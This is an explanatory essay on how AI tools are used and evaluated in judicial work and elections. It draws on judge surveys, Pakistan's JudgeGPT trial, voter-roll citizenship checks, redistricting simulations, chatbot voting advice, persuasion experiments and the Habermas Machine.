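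## AI assistants in judges' daily work

Judges who use AI mostly use it for office work, such as finding cases and summarising documents. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025. Of the 112 who replied, about 62% had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work, but only 22% used one every week or every day. The judges also chose from a list of tasks:

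| Task | Judges who used AI for it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in a case, such as letters | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Drafting documents filed in a case, such as orders | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last figure represents two judges. On the same question, 51% said they did not use AI in their work, including 15 judges who had just reported using one of the tools. So whether "most" federal judges use AI depends on how researchers ask.

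Daniel Linna, one of the survey's authors, says in Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026) that a random sample provides a good foundation for extrapolating to all federal judges. But the judges chose whether to answer. The true share of the 502 sampled judges who have used the tools could be as low as 14%, if none of those who didn't answer has used them, or as high as 91%, if all of them have. Neither extreme is likely, but judges who dislike AI or would rather not discuss their use of it may well have ignored the email.

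About 40% of the judges said that their staff used AI for legal research, and a few wrote that they did not know what their staff did. About a quarter had no official policy on AI use.

### From the filings to the draft

Suppose a warehouse worker sues her former employer. She says the company sacked her for reporting a faulty forklift, and the company says she was always late. The judge has three days to read 600 pages before the hearing, and can use an AI assistant.

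She might start by asking for a summary of the filings. The Justice Speakers Institute, a judicial education group, warns of "evidentiary laundering", in which a summary leaves out the doubts and error rates in technical evidence. If an engineer wrote that the truck's brakes were probably worn, but that his test gives a false alarm one time in five, the summary may include only that the brakes were worn, and the judge would then start out more certain than the engineer was.

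Compiling a chronology requires judgement, although it looks like an even safer task, because someone or something has to choose the events. In an interview quoted by Althouse (2026), Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey, said that his clerks would spend up to an hour on a chronology that an AI tool produces instantly. He called the tool "just an extra set of eyes". In the worker's case, the company recorded its warnings about lateness in dated emails, but she reported the truck to her supervisor in a conversation some time in the spring. A tool that builds its timeline from dates could list three warnings and a dismissal but leave out the conversation, so that the list would present the company's side even though every entry was correct.

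At the research stage, a tool's choices are harder to see. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) gave an AI agent, a model that can search and open documents by itself, a case about the repeal of some American environmental regulations. The agent had to find out whether the responsible agency had properly answered the objections raised in 88,800 public comments. Running on Claude Fable 5, it produced a structured memo with precise citations in 18 minutes. Ho and Martin checked its steps and found that it had retrieved only the top ten results of each search. If only the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, had raised some point and the agent's search terms missed it, a judge could not tell from the memo that the point had been left out.

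Human researchers also miss things. In a 2010 case, Justice Stephen Breyer of the US Supreme Court attached to his opinion a 43-page survey of officials whom the law protects from dismissal without good cause. Ho and Martin's group at Stanford repeated the survey with its own research system, which searched the federal code in under an hour. The system found 93% of the officials on Breyer's list and at least eight plausible additions. The Supreme Court struck down one of these additional officials' protections about a decade later.

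Judges seem to choose their research tools partly by brand. In the survey, they preferred tools built into familiar legal databases to general ones such as ChatGPT. Ho and Martin think this trust is misplaced. They cite an evaluation, co-written by one of them, in which leading legal research tools gave false information between 17% and 33% of the time. They also asked the tool in Westlaw, a legal database, to compare several states' laws on open government meetings, and it analysed a Pennsylvania law on municipal pensions instead. A single query proves little, but a judge would notice such a mistake only by checking the answer against the statute.

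Judges can also use AI to prepare for a hearing or to do research during it. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had come up. Ho and Martin had a model write questions for the judges in an appeal about TikTok. When they showed a conference audience one real and one generated question, people disagreed about which one came from a human.

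But the generated questions followed the parties' emphasis. An issue that took up half the written arguments also took up about half the questions, whereas judges often use a hearing to ask about what both sides have avoided. In the warehouse case, both lawyers may avoid asking whether other workers with as many late arrivals kept their jobs, because each fears the answer, but the judge needs that question more than another one about the emails.

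If the judge then asks for a draft ruling, the assistant may build it from the same summary, timeline and research. Even if she corrects every sentence she disagrees with, she cannot easily notice that the summary left out a conversation from the spring.

### Pilots in Los Angeles and Shenzhen

In February 2026, Los Angeles County's superior court began testing an AI assistant that covers most of this work, according to *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, a CalMatters article published by LAist. Six judges and their research lawyers use the product, Learned Hand, to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. It combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It can also use samples of a judge's writing, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). That may save editing, but a judge might read a draft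 less critically when it sounds like her.

The court told CalMatters that testing uses motions judges have already decided. The contract, worth roughly $314,000, also permits testing on live cases and plans for tests in criminal, family and probate work. The contract covers motions to exclude evidence from criminal trials. Under the court's policy, judges have to disclose AI use only if AI wrote the whole document, so a litigant might never learn that AI had drafted most of a ruling. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it has not published results.

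One Los Angeles judge, speaking anonymously, feared that courts would use the tool's tentative decisions as a reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis". This would be a form of anchoring, and a reasoned draft would probably influence a judge more than a throw of the dice. In neighbouring Riverside County, seven of the court's lawyers can use the tool, mainly for research memos, and the court says that nobody uses it for tentative rulings.

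*The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) describes a much larger system at the Shenzhen Intermediate Court in China, which covers 85 steps in handling a case and almost all civil and commercial cases. Zhang and Xu take these figures from other publications and credit the system with notable efficiency gains. The number of steps indicates how much of the court's work the system covers, but not whether it changes judges' decisions.

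### The Pakistan trial

The best evidence about the effects of an assistant comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 30 in England and Wales. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, report an experiment with 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total. The researchers built an assistant called JudgeGPT with the national judicial academy and divided the judges at random into three groups:

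| Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| 180 | Yes | General course on technology and law |
| 182 | No | General course on technology and law |

JudgeGPT combines a language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family with a library of 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes, which the researchers split into short passages. When a judge types a question, the system picks search terms and ranks the passages by how well their words match those terms. It adds the ten highest-ranked passages to the question, and the model writes an answer with footnotes that link to the passages. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only the cases supplied.

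This design makes invented cases less likely and easier to catch. It also has a limitation like the one Ho and Martin found in their agent's searches. A ruling that would decide the case could rank eleventh and never reach the model because it uses different words for the same idea.

The specific training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments. It taught judges to check answers against sources and warned them about open-ended legal questions, which are especially likely to produce made-up answers. It also increased use of the tool. After forty weeks, judges with this training had sent an average of more than 200 prompts each, compared with fewer than 50 for judges who had the tool but only the general course.

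### More cases closed

Mehmood and colleagues used official records, which count cases by district rather than by judge, to test whether courts closed more cases. They compared the share of each district's judges who had received JudgeGPT and the specific training in March 2024 with the change in the number of cases the district resolved that year.

Districts where a larger share of judges had the tool resolved more cases, about 92 more a year for each percentage point. In the median district, where about 20% of judges had it, that comes to 1,848 extra cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,200. Judges with the tool did not report longer hours or a heavier workload.

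The estimate is surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced a 6.3% rise by themselves, each of them must have resolved about 32% more cases. An average judge in the study decides 115 cases a month, so that would mean about 36 more. But these judges sent JudgeGPT only about 22 prompts a month, or about one per working day. The result is possible, since one good template could speed up dozens of similar orders, but the true effect may well be smaller.

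Caution is also needed because the researchers randomised judges, not districts, and the judges had volunteered for the course. A district could have a high share of treated judges partly because its judges were keen to improve, and such a court might have sped up anyway. However, districts with many and few treated judges had similar trends before 2024, and the result held up in a range of statistical checks. The researchers also did not include the case records in the plan they registered before the trial, because they did not yet have them.

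The records also cannot show how much of the rise was due to training, because they end in December 2024 and the two groups that took the general course did not start until February 2025. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that most of the gains disappear without targeted training. The trial supports this for judges' use of the tool, but nobody has measured how many extra cases judges resolve when they have JudgeGPT but no training.

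### Whether the rulings got worse

Faster courts are no benefit if they make more mistakes. Mehmood and colleagues found no rise, and perhaps a very small fall, in appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. These appeals went to other judges within the trial courts, and it may take years to learn whether higher courts will overturn more of the rulings. The figures also leave out bad rulings that people could not afford to appeal.

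The researchers collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had written before and after the training. Detection software classed more of the text in later opinions by judges with JudgeGPT as AI-generated, but the opinions' length and readability hardly changed. To assess quality, the researchers used a GPT model to compare pairs of opinions by the same judge, without labelling which was earlier. The model rated the later opinion as better in 59% of pairs from judges with the tool and specific training, and in 42% of pairs from the control group.

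A GPT model may rate prose higher simply because another GPT model has polished it. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers judged a sample of the pairs, and their combined judgement matched the model's 71% of the time, about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. So the measure probably captures something that lawyers value. But the lawyers and the model were only comparing texts, and an opinion can set out its facts clearly while leaving out a conversation that should have decided the case.

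### What judges asked for

The researchers could read the judges' prompts, which shows how judges use AI better than asking them would. Nearly 60% of the prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the wording.

In the remaining fifth of prompts, judges handed over substantive work. They asked JudgeGPT to assess what the right decision was, to produce the reasoning, or to write an order with little input from them. At that rate, a trained judge sending 200 prompts in 40 weeks would send about one such prompt a week. The prompts do not show whether the judge then adopted the answer, rejected it or used it to test a view she already held.

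Specific training led judges to use AI more for editing and summarising text, and more often to reach a decision before asking it for the wording. This is encouraging, but some judges who had heard all the warnings still delegated decisions to AI. In the American survey, only two judges admitted to using AI to make decisions. That figure may be accurate, since courts and habits differ between the two countries. But judges also have good reason to under-report this use, and no American study has compared their answers with what they typed into AI tools.

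JudgeGPT ran on a model that is now old, and The Decoder suggests that newer models would bring larger gains. Newer models would probably write better drafts and cite fewer nonexistent cases. But a busy judge also has more reason to ask a more reliable assistant for the decision itself.

### Invented material in judges' own orders

Some judges, like some lawyers, have relied on material that AI made up. Ho and Martin report that two US federal judges, in Mississippi and New Jersey according to LAist, acknowledged that staff had used AI to draft orders containing invented material. One of the judges attributed invented quotations to the defendants and said that motions to dismiss had failed when they had succeeded.

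When a lawyer cites a fake case, the other side has a strong incentive to look it up. Nobody has that role when a judge's staff draft an order, so the mistake may go unnoticed until the order has taken effect. The losing party must then tell the judge that her ruling cites a case that doesn't exist.

Fake cases are easy to detect because software can check automatically whether a citation exists. One judge in the survey described how a clerk asked an AI tool to repeat a memo she had already written. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI version did not exist. Tools with access to a legal database can reduce this problem, but Jaitley and colleagues point out that it is harder to prevent a tool from misdescribing a real case. Someone has to read the case to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

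Even the suspicion of AI use can affect how people see a ruling. When the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the Texas case *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott* in February 2026, Judge Edith Jones noted that the district judge had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI on some aspects of a Texas election case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, she wrote that it was "uncertain" whether this was the same case, but warned that the public must not perceive judges as outsourcing their judgment.

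The district judge was Rodriguez, who uses AI for chronologies. JetStream, a technology vendor, says that he finished his opinion before running the evidence through AI to compare the results. If so, the AI could not have influenced the ruling, and this order best protects a judge from automation bias. The appeals court's remark could discourage other judges from being as open, which would make it harder to learn how they use these tools.

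### Whether drafting is part of deciding

Supporters of AI drafting argue that judges already delegate this work. The Daily Journal's *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it*, a reply to a retired judge's warning, points out that clerks and staff lawyers draft tentative rulings every day, which judges then revise and sign. American courts have worked this way for over a century, and it is not generally considered an abdication of the judge's role. On this view, a judge decides by choosing the result and approving the reasons, so it matters little who or what drafts them.

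In *Keep humans on the bench*, the retired Los Angeles judge John Kralik worries about how the push for efficiency will affect judicial independence and human judgement. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, predicts that AI will make opinions easier to produce but less deliberative.

The best reason to think drafting is part of deciding is that writing can change the writer's mind. Judges sometimes complain that an opinion "won't write". A judge may be sure that the warehouse worker should lose, and then find that she cannot explain why the company put up with the lateness for two years and acted only after the report about the truck. The difficulty is a sign that her conclusion may be wrong. If she asks a language model for an opinion dismissing the claim, she loses this warning, because the model can write fluent reasons for either side, as models did when Suttle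 and Lillis had them argue both sides of real appeals.

A clerk's draft also spares the judge the struggle of writing, so the comparison with clerks is partly fair. Perhaps it shows that some judges already delegate too much. But a clerk who gets stuck on those two years can tell the judge. Schlegel, a judge who finds AI memos very useful, writes in *The tool followed my instructions* that the tool answers the questions it receives, whereas an experienced clerk "can see the question behind the question". Judges could tell a tool to raise objections, but it might raise them even when the case contained no real difficulty. Clerks also work for one judge at a time, so one clerk's blind spot does not spread through a whole court.

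Supporters also argue that help with routine work frees judges to think about hard cases. The Pakistani results so far do not support this. Trained judges reported about the same hours of research and writing as before and, if the estimates are right, resolved more cases, which means they spent less time on each one. With 2.26 million cases waiting in the country's courts, this may be the right choice, since even a fair ruling does little good after ten years. A court with a smaller backlog could give hard cases more time, but only if it did not judge the tool mainly by how many cases it closed.

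The answer probably depends on which part of the document AI drafts. Listing hearing dates takes little judgement, though the forklift chronology shows that even a list of dates can mislead. The judge has to test her view when she explains why one witness was more believable than another, so she could write that paragraph herself and leave the procedural history to the tool. If she wants the tool to draft the whole document, she could first write down the result and her main reasons in a few sentences, and go back to the file if she has trouble doing so.

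### A court-run place to test AI

Ho and Martin want the US judiciary to run its own secure testing environment, which they call a playground. Judges and clerks could put the same research question to models from several companies, inspect the searches behind each answer, and compare the results with ordinary research. At first, they would use only public records. The system would record which version of a model produced each answer, since an update can change the results.

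The contracts would forbid companies from keeping what judges type or training models on it. AI companies also appear in court, so a company that could read a judge's prompts might learn which of its arguments she doubted and adjust its case. Ho and Martin also want to stop vendors from giving courts a special version that hides the flaws other users see.

Such a system need not cost much. Stanford's version serves nearly 40,000 people with one or two full-time engineers, some extra help, and model fees of tens of thousands of dollars a month. South Korea's Supreme Court is developing its own model for sentencing, for more than $7 million. Ho and Martin think American courts lack the technical capacity to develop their own model, and that doing so would mean relying on smaller, open models.

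A playground would help judges discover that a tool reads only ten search results or invents statutes. It would be less useful for detecting whether a tool steers them, because judges read more sceptically when trying out software on a quiet afternoon than when they have a hearing the next morning. To measure steering, a court could give two groups of judges the same closed case, with an AI summary that mentions the conversation about the forklift for one group and omits it for the other, and let both groups open the full file. If the groups ruled differently, the court would know that its judges were deciding from the summary.

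## AI in elections

One judge or a small panel usually decides a court case, but an election involves several kinds of decision made by different people. Officials decide who may vote and which ballots count, somebody draws the districts, and voters choose between candidates. Groups of citizens sometimes also try to agree on a policy before anyone votes on it. People now use software in all of these decisions.

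### Matching voter records

Nobody may vote twice in a US presidential election. The rule is easy to code, but each state keeps its own voter roll, so officials have to work out whether two records belong to the same person. A simple program matches records with the same first name, last name and date of birth.

Matching names and dates of birth are weaker evidence of double voting than they seem, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of people. Suppose 200 voters named Michael Smith were born in 1970. They form 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs, and each pair has about a 1 in 365 chance of sharing a birthday. About 55 pairs would match by coincidence even if nobody had voted twice.

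Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, used this reasoning to estimate double voting in the 2012 presidential election. For *n* votes cast under one name and birth year, let *m* be the number of pairs that share a birthday and *c* the chance that two such people share one by coincidence. Then:

estimated double votes = (*m* − *c* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2) / (1 − *c*)

If 60 pairs of Michael Smiths matched, the estimate would be about 5.5 double votes, but it would not show which pairs were double votes. The researchers also allowed for links between names and birthdays, since people called June are often born in June. An earlier method that accounted less for such patterns gives an estimate about ten times as high on the same data.

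Goel and colleagues estimated that 97% of the pairs of votes recorded under the same name and date of birth came from two different people. The rest amounted to about one double vote for every 4,000 voters. This figure is probably too high, because officials sometimes record a vote against the wrong name. For example, Charles Jeter, a state legislator in North Carolina, appeared to have voted in two states in 2004 because his mother had signed the South Carolina poll book next to his old registration instead of her own. Such errors in 1.3% of registrations would explain nearly all the apparent double votes.

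The researchers also examined Crosscheck, a programme through which states compared their voter rolls. Before the 2012 election, it gave Iowa a list of 100,140 pairs of matching registrations. In 25,987 of these pairs, the last four digits of the social security number also matched, so both registrations almost certainly belonged to one person, such as someone who had moved. The table shows how people used these double registrations.

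| Registration used to vote in 2012 | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both | 7 |
| Only the one with the earlier date | 2,542 |
| Only the other one | 9,430 |
| Neither | 14,008 |

Crosscheck advised states to cancel the registration with the earlier date in each pair. Doing so for all these pairs would have prevented at most seven double votes and obstructed 2,542 people who had voted only once, more than 300 for each double vote. Other pairs were harder to judge. For 65% of the pairs on Iowa's list, at least one record had no social security digits, so officials could not easily tell whether the two records belonged to the same person.

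### Checking citizenship

Checking voter rolls for noncitizens has a similar problem. Suppose a roll contains a million people, 100 of them noncitizens, and a check flags all 100. The chance that a flagged person is a noncitizen then depends on how often the check also flags citizens.

| Citizens wrongly flagged | False flags | Total flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 1,100 | 9% |
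| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | about 200 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | about 110 | 91% |

The check in the first row classifies 99.9% of citizens correctly, yet ten out of every eleven people it flags are citizens.

These proportions are realistic. In 2025 the Trump administration expanded SAVE, a federal system for checking immigrants' eligibility for benefits, so that states could check their whole voter rolls. An investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found that seven states had checked about 35 million voters and identified roughly 4,200 of them (about 0.01%) as noncitizens, some wrongly.

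The Washington Times (2026) reports that SAVE's accuracy rate was 98% in 2025. That figure comes from manual reviews by agency staff. It cannot mean that SAVE flags 2% of citizens, because it would then have flagged about 700,000 people in those seven states. Finding out how reliable the flags are requires investigating the people flagged.

In Texas, the federal citizenship-checking system SAVE flagged 2,724 of more than 18 million voters as possible noncitizens. By September 2026 the state had confirmed that 578 of them, or 21%, were citizens, and had referred 117 cases for investigation, according to KERA News' *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (2026). About 2,000 were in neither group. In Missouri, St. Louis County's list shrank from 691 names to 133 after federal officials added passport data. In another Missouri county, the second person on the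 list was a man whom the clerk's own staff had helped to register at his naturalisation ceremony.

SAVE makes such mistakes because it first checks citizenship information from the Social Security Administration. Immigrants often get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and the record may not show the change. The Department of Homeland Security has better records, but searching them requires an immigration number that voter rolls do not contain. The errors therefore mainly affect naturalised citizens, and a low error rate for the whole population hides a much higher rate among them.

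The harm also depends on how officials treat flagged voters. Missouri told counties to temporarily bar flagged voters from voting before anyone had confirmed the results. The Texas Tribune reports that Texas counties asked flagged voters for proof of citizenship and cancelled the registrations of those who did not reply within 30 days. This treats a missing answer as evidence that someone is not a citizen. The programmers who encoded the British Nationality Act avoided this error by making their program ask about an abandoned baby's parents. Texas's driving licence agency already had proof of citizenship for many of the flagged voters, but the state did not ask it to check the list until May 2026, about seven months after sending the names to counties.

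Officials who defend SAVE say it only supplies information and states must decide how to use it. SAVE has also found real mistakes. In Denton County, Texas, staff established the status of 26 flagged voters. Twelve were citizens. The other 14 were not, and had said so on their forms, but election workers had registered them anyway. It is therefore reasonable to check a voter's file because of a flag, but a flag is a poor reason to suspend their vote.

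A list that the federal government sent to California in October 2026 was much worse. The Justice Department made it by comparing a commercially bought voter file with a list of people with immigration numbers, according to Mother Jones' *Trump’s list of alleged noncitizen voters in California* (2026). Naturalised citizens may have such numbers from before they became citizens. Analysts at the University of California, Los Angeles found that 8,880 of the 20,930 names (42%) were not on the state's current voter roll, according to Long Beach Post's *Over 40% of names on DOJ list of alleged noncitizens*.

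The analysts were working for the side suing the government, and the federal prosecutor in Los Angeles called their report "bogus". But county officials found serious errors too. *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that some birth dates on Santa Cruz County's list were in the future, such as 2044. Courts refused to stop California from counting the ballots, and the department dropped its lawsuit after the election.

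Timing makes these errors harder to correct. North Carolina sent letters to nearly 1,400 flagged voters two days before early voting began, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026). The recipients could all still vote, but some might reasonably have thought they couldn't and stayed at home.

### Comparing signatures

Many American states compare the signature on a postal ballot's envelope with one on file, and some counties use software for the first comparison. The software scores how similar the signatures are, using features such as the slant and proportions of the letters. Signatures that score above a chosen threshold pass, and staff examine the rest. In 2020 Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, used software that approved about 30% of signatures. The Trump campaign sued to stop the county from using it and lost.

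Forged signatures are rare, so base rates matter here too. Suppose a county receives 100,000 envelopes, ten of them forged, and the software passes 99% of the genuine ones. Staff then review about 1,000 genuine envelopes. If they wrongly reject 5% of those, 50 lawful voters lose their votes unless the county lets them confirm their signatures. Raising the threshold might catch another forgery, but it would also put more lawful votes at risk.

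Human reviewers do not necessarily make signature checks fairer. Washington's state auditor reported in 2022 that counties had rejected black voters' ballots at about four times the rate of white voters' in the 2020 general election, though the audit found no evidence of bias in the reviewers' decisions. Software trained on past decisions could reproduce this gap without anyone knowing its cause. Software that can approve signatures but not reject them is safer for voters, because a person must look at the envelope before a ballot is rejected.

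### Drawing districts

A party that controls how electoral districts are drawn can pack opposing voters into a few districts and spread the rest too thinly to win elsewhere. This is called gerrymandering. It is hard to prove from election results alone, because where a party's supporters live can also leave it with few seats.

Computer-drawn maps help to separate the two causes. One common method, called recombination, starts with any lawful map made up of small voting precincts. The program merges two neighbouring districts, links all their precincts into a random network without loops, then cuts one link so that the two pieces have nearly equal populations. Those pieces become the new districts. The program repeats this thousands of times and can reject maps that break other rules, for instance by splitting too many counties.

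Researchers then use precinct-level votes from a past election to count how many seats each party would have won on each map. If a party wins six or seven seats on nearly all the computer-drawn maps but ten on the legislature's map, geography and the rules used to draw the maps are unlikely to explain the difference.

Experts used this kind of evidence against North Carolina's 2016 map, which gave Republicans ten of 13 seats in Congress. Jowei Chen, a political scientist, used another algorithm to produce 3,000 maps that followed the state's own criteria apart from partisan advantage. Justice Elena Kagan recounted in her dissent in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) that all of them would have elected at least one more Democrat, and 77% would have elected three or four more. The Supreme Court's majority still held that federal courts could not decide such cases, because they had no suitable legal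 standard for how much partisanship is too much.

Comparing a district map with thousands of computer-generated alternatives can show that it is unusual, but it cannot settle what counts as fair. In a two-party state with ten districts, if 35% of the voters in every precinct support one party, that party loses every district on every possible map. People who think a fair map is one drawn without regard to party will accept this result, while those who think seats should roughly match votes will say the party deserves three or four.

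Massachusetts comes close to this example. In 2019, the mathematician Moon Duchin and colleagues found that in some elections where Republicans won over 30% of the vote, no possible map would have given them a majority in even one of the state's nine districts, because Republican voters were spread too evenly.

Other ideas of fairness also conflict. Some people want close contests in as many districts as possible, so that politicians have to listen to voters. But if every district is close, a small swing can give one party every seat. Others want to keep a town or an ethnic community in one district, even if that makes the district safe for one party.

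The comparison also depends on choices about fairness, because someone has to choose the program's rules. A program set to keep counties whole may produce a different range of results from one that ignores county boundaries. Mapmakers can abuse the method by searching thousands of maps for the one that helps their party most while still looking ordinary. The method works best when mapmakers have already publicly committed to their criteria.

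### Chatbots as voting advisers

Dutch voters have long used online tools to choose between their many parties. With StemWijzer, for instance, a user agrees or disagrees with policy statements and can mark some as especially important. The tool compares her answers with the parties' recorded positions and ranks the parties by how well they match. It uses a simple coded rule, and anyone can see why a party came first.

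Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority compared four well-known chatbots with the voting aids StemWijzer and Kieskompas. The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases, whatever the user asked, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). One chatbot did so in more than 80% of cases. The far-right PVV came first in 30% of cases and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). The authority said these two parties "hoovered up" voters' right-wing or left-wing preferences.

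Security Management's *AP waarschuwt* reports that the chatbots almost never put some parties first, including the Christian Democratic CDA. The CDA was among the leading parties in the polls, so the chatbots were not simply favouring popular parties. They also rarely put the centrist D66 first, and it went on to win the most votes. D66's victory shows how unrepresentative the advice was, though it does not prove that any particular piece of advice was wrong.

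One plausible cause is that the chatbots had read far more about the two parties that commentators treat as the opposite ends of Dutch politics. If so, a voter who wanted less immigration and better public transport might be matched with the PVV because of her view on immigration, even if a smaller party suited her better on both issues. Newer chatbots may do better, particularly if they look up the parties' positions, or if they leave the matching to a tool like StemWijzer and only explain the result. The authority's other objection would still apply to a chatbot that did the matching itself. The authority's deputy head, Monique Verdier, said that the way chatbots work is "unclear and difficult to verify" (The Jakarta Post, *Don’t ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog*, 2025).

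Most Dutch voters did not plan to use AI for voting advice. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) describes a survey in which 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to do so, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. But even a small group of voters can affect the result of a close election if the same few systems push them all in the same direction.

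### Persuading voters

The Dutch chatbots gave skewed advice even though nobody seems to have asked them to favour a party. A campaign could instruct a chatbot to win votes, and experiments suggest that this can work.

In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that argued for a particular candidate. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points. The effect was probably smaller in the US because voters had already heard so much about both candidates.

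Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). Further training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most persuasive approaches filled the conversation with factual claims, but they also tended to make those claims less accurate.

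A newer study by Hackenburg and others, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared AI systems with skilled people in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts had chosen their own issues, done research, practised for hours and could earn a £1,000 bonus.

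The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from supplying more information more quickly. When the researchers limited an AI system to human typing speed and message length, coached experts did just as well. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. The canvassers had to work by text, which may not be what they do best.

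The donation result makes it harder to dismiss these effects as changes only in what people say on a survey. But giving to a children's charity is different from abandoning a party one has supported for years, and none of these experiments measured how people voted. The participants had also agreed to have a conversation, whereas a voter can close the window when a campaign's chatbot disagrees with her.

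Persuasion is not harmful in itself. A voter who changes her vote after learning that a party plans to close her local hospital is making a better-informed choice. But a campaign's chatbot may give her 20 claims in five minutes, with no time to check them and nobody present to contradict the false ones. A court hears both sides before it decides, whereas a voter talking privately with the chatbot hears only one, and the opposing party may never know which claims it needs to answer.

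### Drafting a statement that a group can accept

A chatbot can also help people find a position they share. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of such a system in *Science*, titled *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named the system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that free and reasoned discussion can produce agreement.

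The system works with a small group, usually about five people. Each person writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts several statements meant to express the group's shared view. A second model, trained on people's earlier ratings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system combines these predicted rankings to choose a draft, and the members write criticisms of it. The language model uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the members choose between them.

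How the system combines rankings affects which statement the group sees. Suppose five neighbours are discussing whether to close their street to cars, and the three draft statements are to close it, close it at weekends, or keep it open.

| Neighbours | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Close it | Weekends | Keep it open |
| Two | Keep it open | Weekends | Close it |
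| One | Weekends | Close it | Keep it open |

Only one of the five neighbours likes the weekend plan best, but three prefer it to closing the street completely, and three prefer it to keeping the street open. The Habermas Machine's rule compares drafts in pairs like this, so it would choose the weekend plan. Counting only first choices would eliminate this compromise and leave the other two drafts tied.

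The trials involved more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by a human mediator 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided after the process. The revised statements incorporated criticisms from the minority and did not simply repeat the majority's view. The team repeated the process in a virtual citizens' assembly recruited to reflect the British population.

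A preference of 56% is modest. The human mediators were also participants who had been given the job, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would compare with an experienced professional. But even if the system is no better than a professional, it can work with thousands of small groups at once, and few governments would pay for that many mediators.

People who agree on a general statement may still disagree about specifics. Everyone can accept "Young people deserve a greater say in decisions that affect them" and still disagree about whether a sixteen-year-old should vote. The system also did not check the facts in people's opinions, so if a group shared a false belief, the system could have repeated it in a better-written statement. Even a precise and accurate agreement can be unfair to people outside the group, for example if the five neighbours all agree to send the traffic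 down the next street.

Some critics object that the participants write to a machine instead of talking to each other. A man who hears his neighbour explain why she needs to park near her door may see her differently, and that could matter more than the final wording. The trials measured whether opinions moved closer together, which is not quite the same as whether participants saw each other differently. An assembly could use the system to prepare a first draft and then let people argue about it in person. The assembly should also let them reject every draft, because a record of disagreement is sometimes more useful to a government than a compromise.

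### AI in office and digital delegates

The Habermas Machine leaves the choice to the group, but a few politicians have given AI a public office, at least in name. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant on the government's website, as a minister responsible for public procurement. He said it would make public tenders free of corruption.

Awarding contracts suits software better than most of a minister's work does, because a tender has published criteria that a program can apply to every bidder in the same way. A program also has no friends or relatives to favour. But an official who wants to help a friend can write the criteria to suit him or choose which documents the system receives. Corruption could then move to an earlier stage that fewer people watch. A minister also has to answer to parliament and can lose her job when something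 goes wrong. The presidential decree kept formal responsibility with a person by making Rama himself responsible for creating and running Diella.

In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, on a promise to let a chatbot make his decisions, and lost. If he had won, he would have held the office himself and could have ignored the chatbot at any time, so voters would have been relying on his promise as well as on the software.

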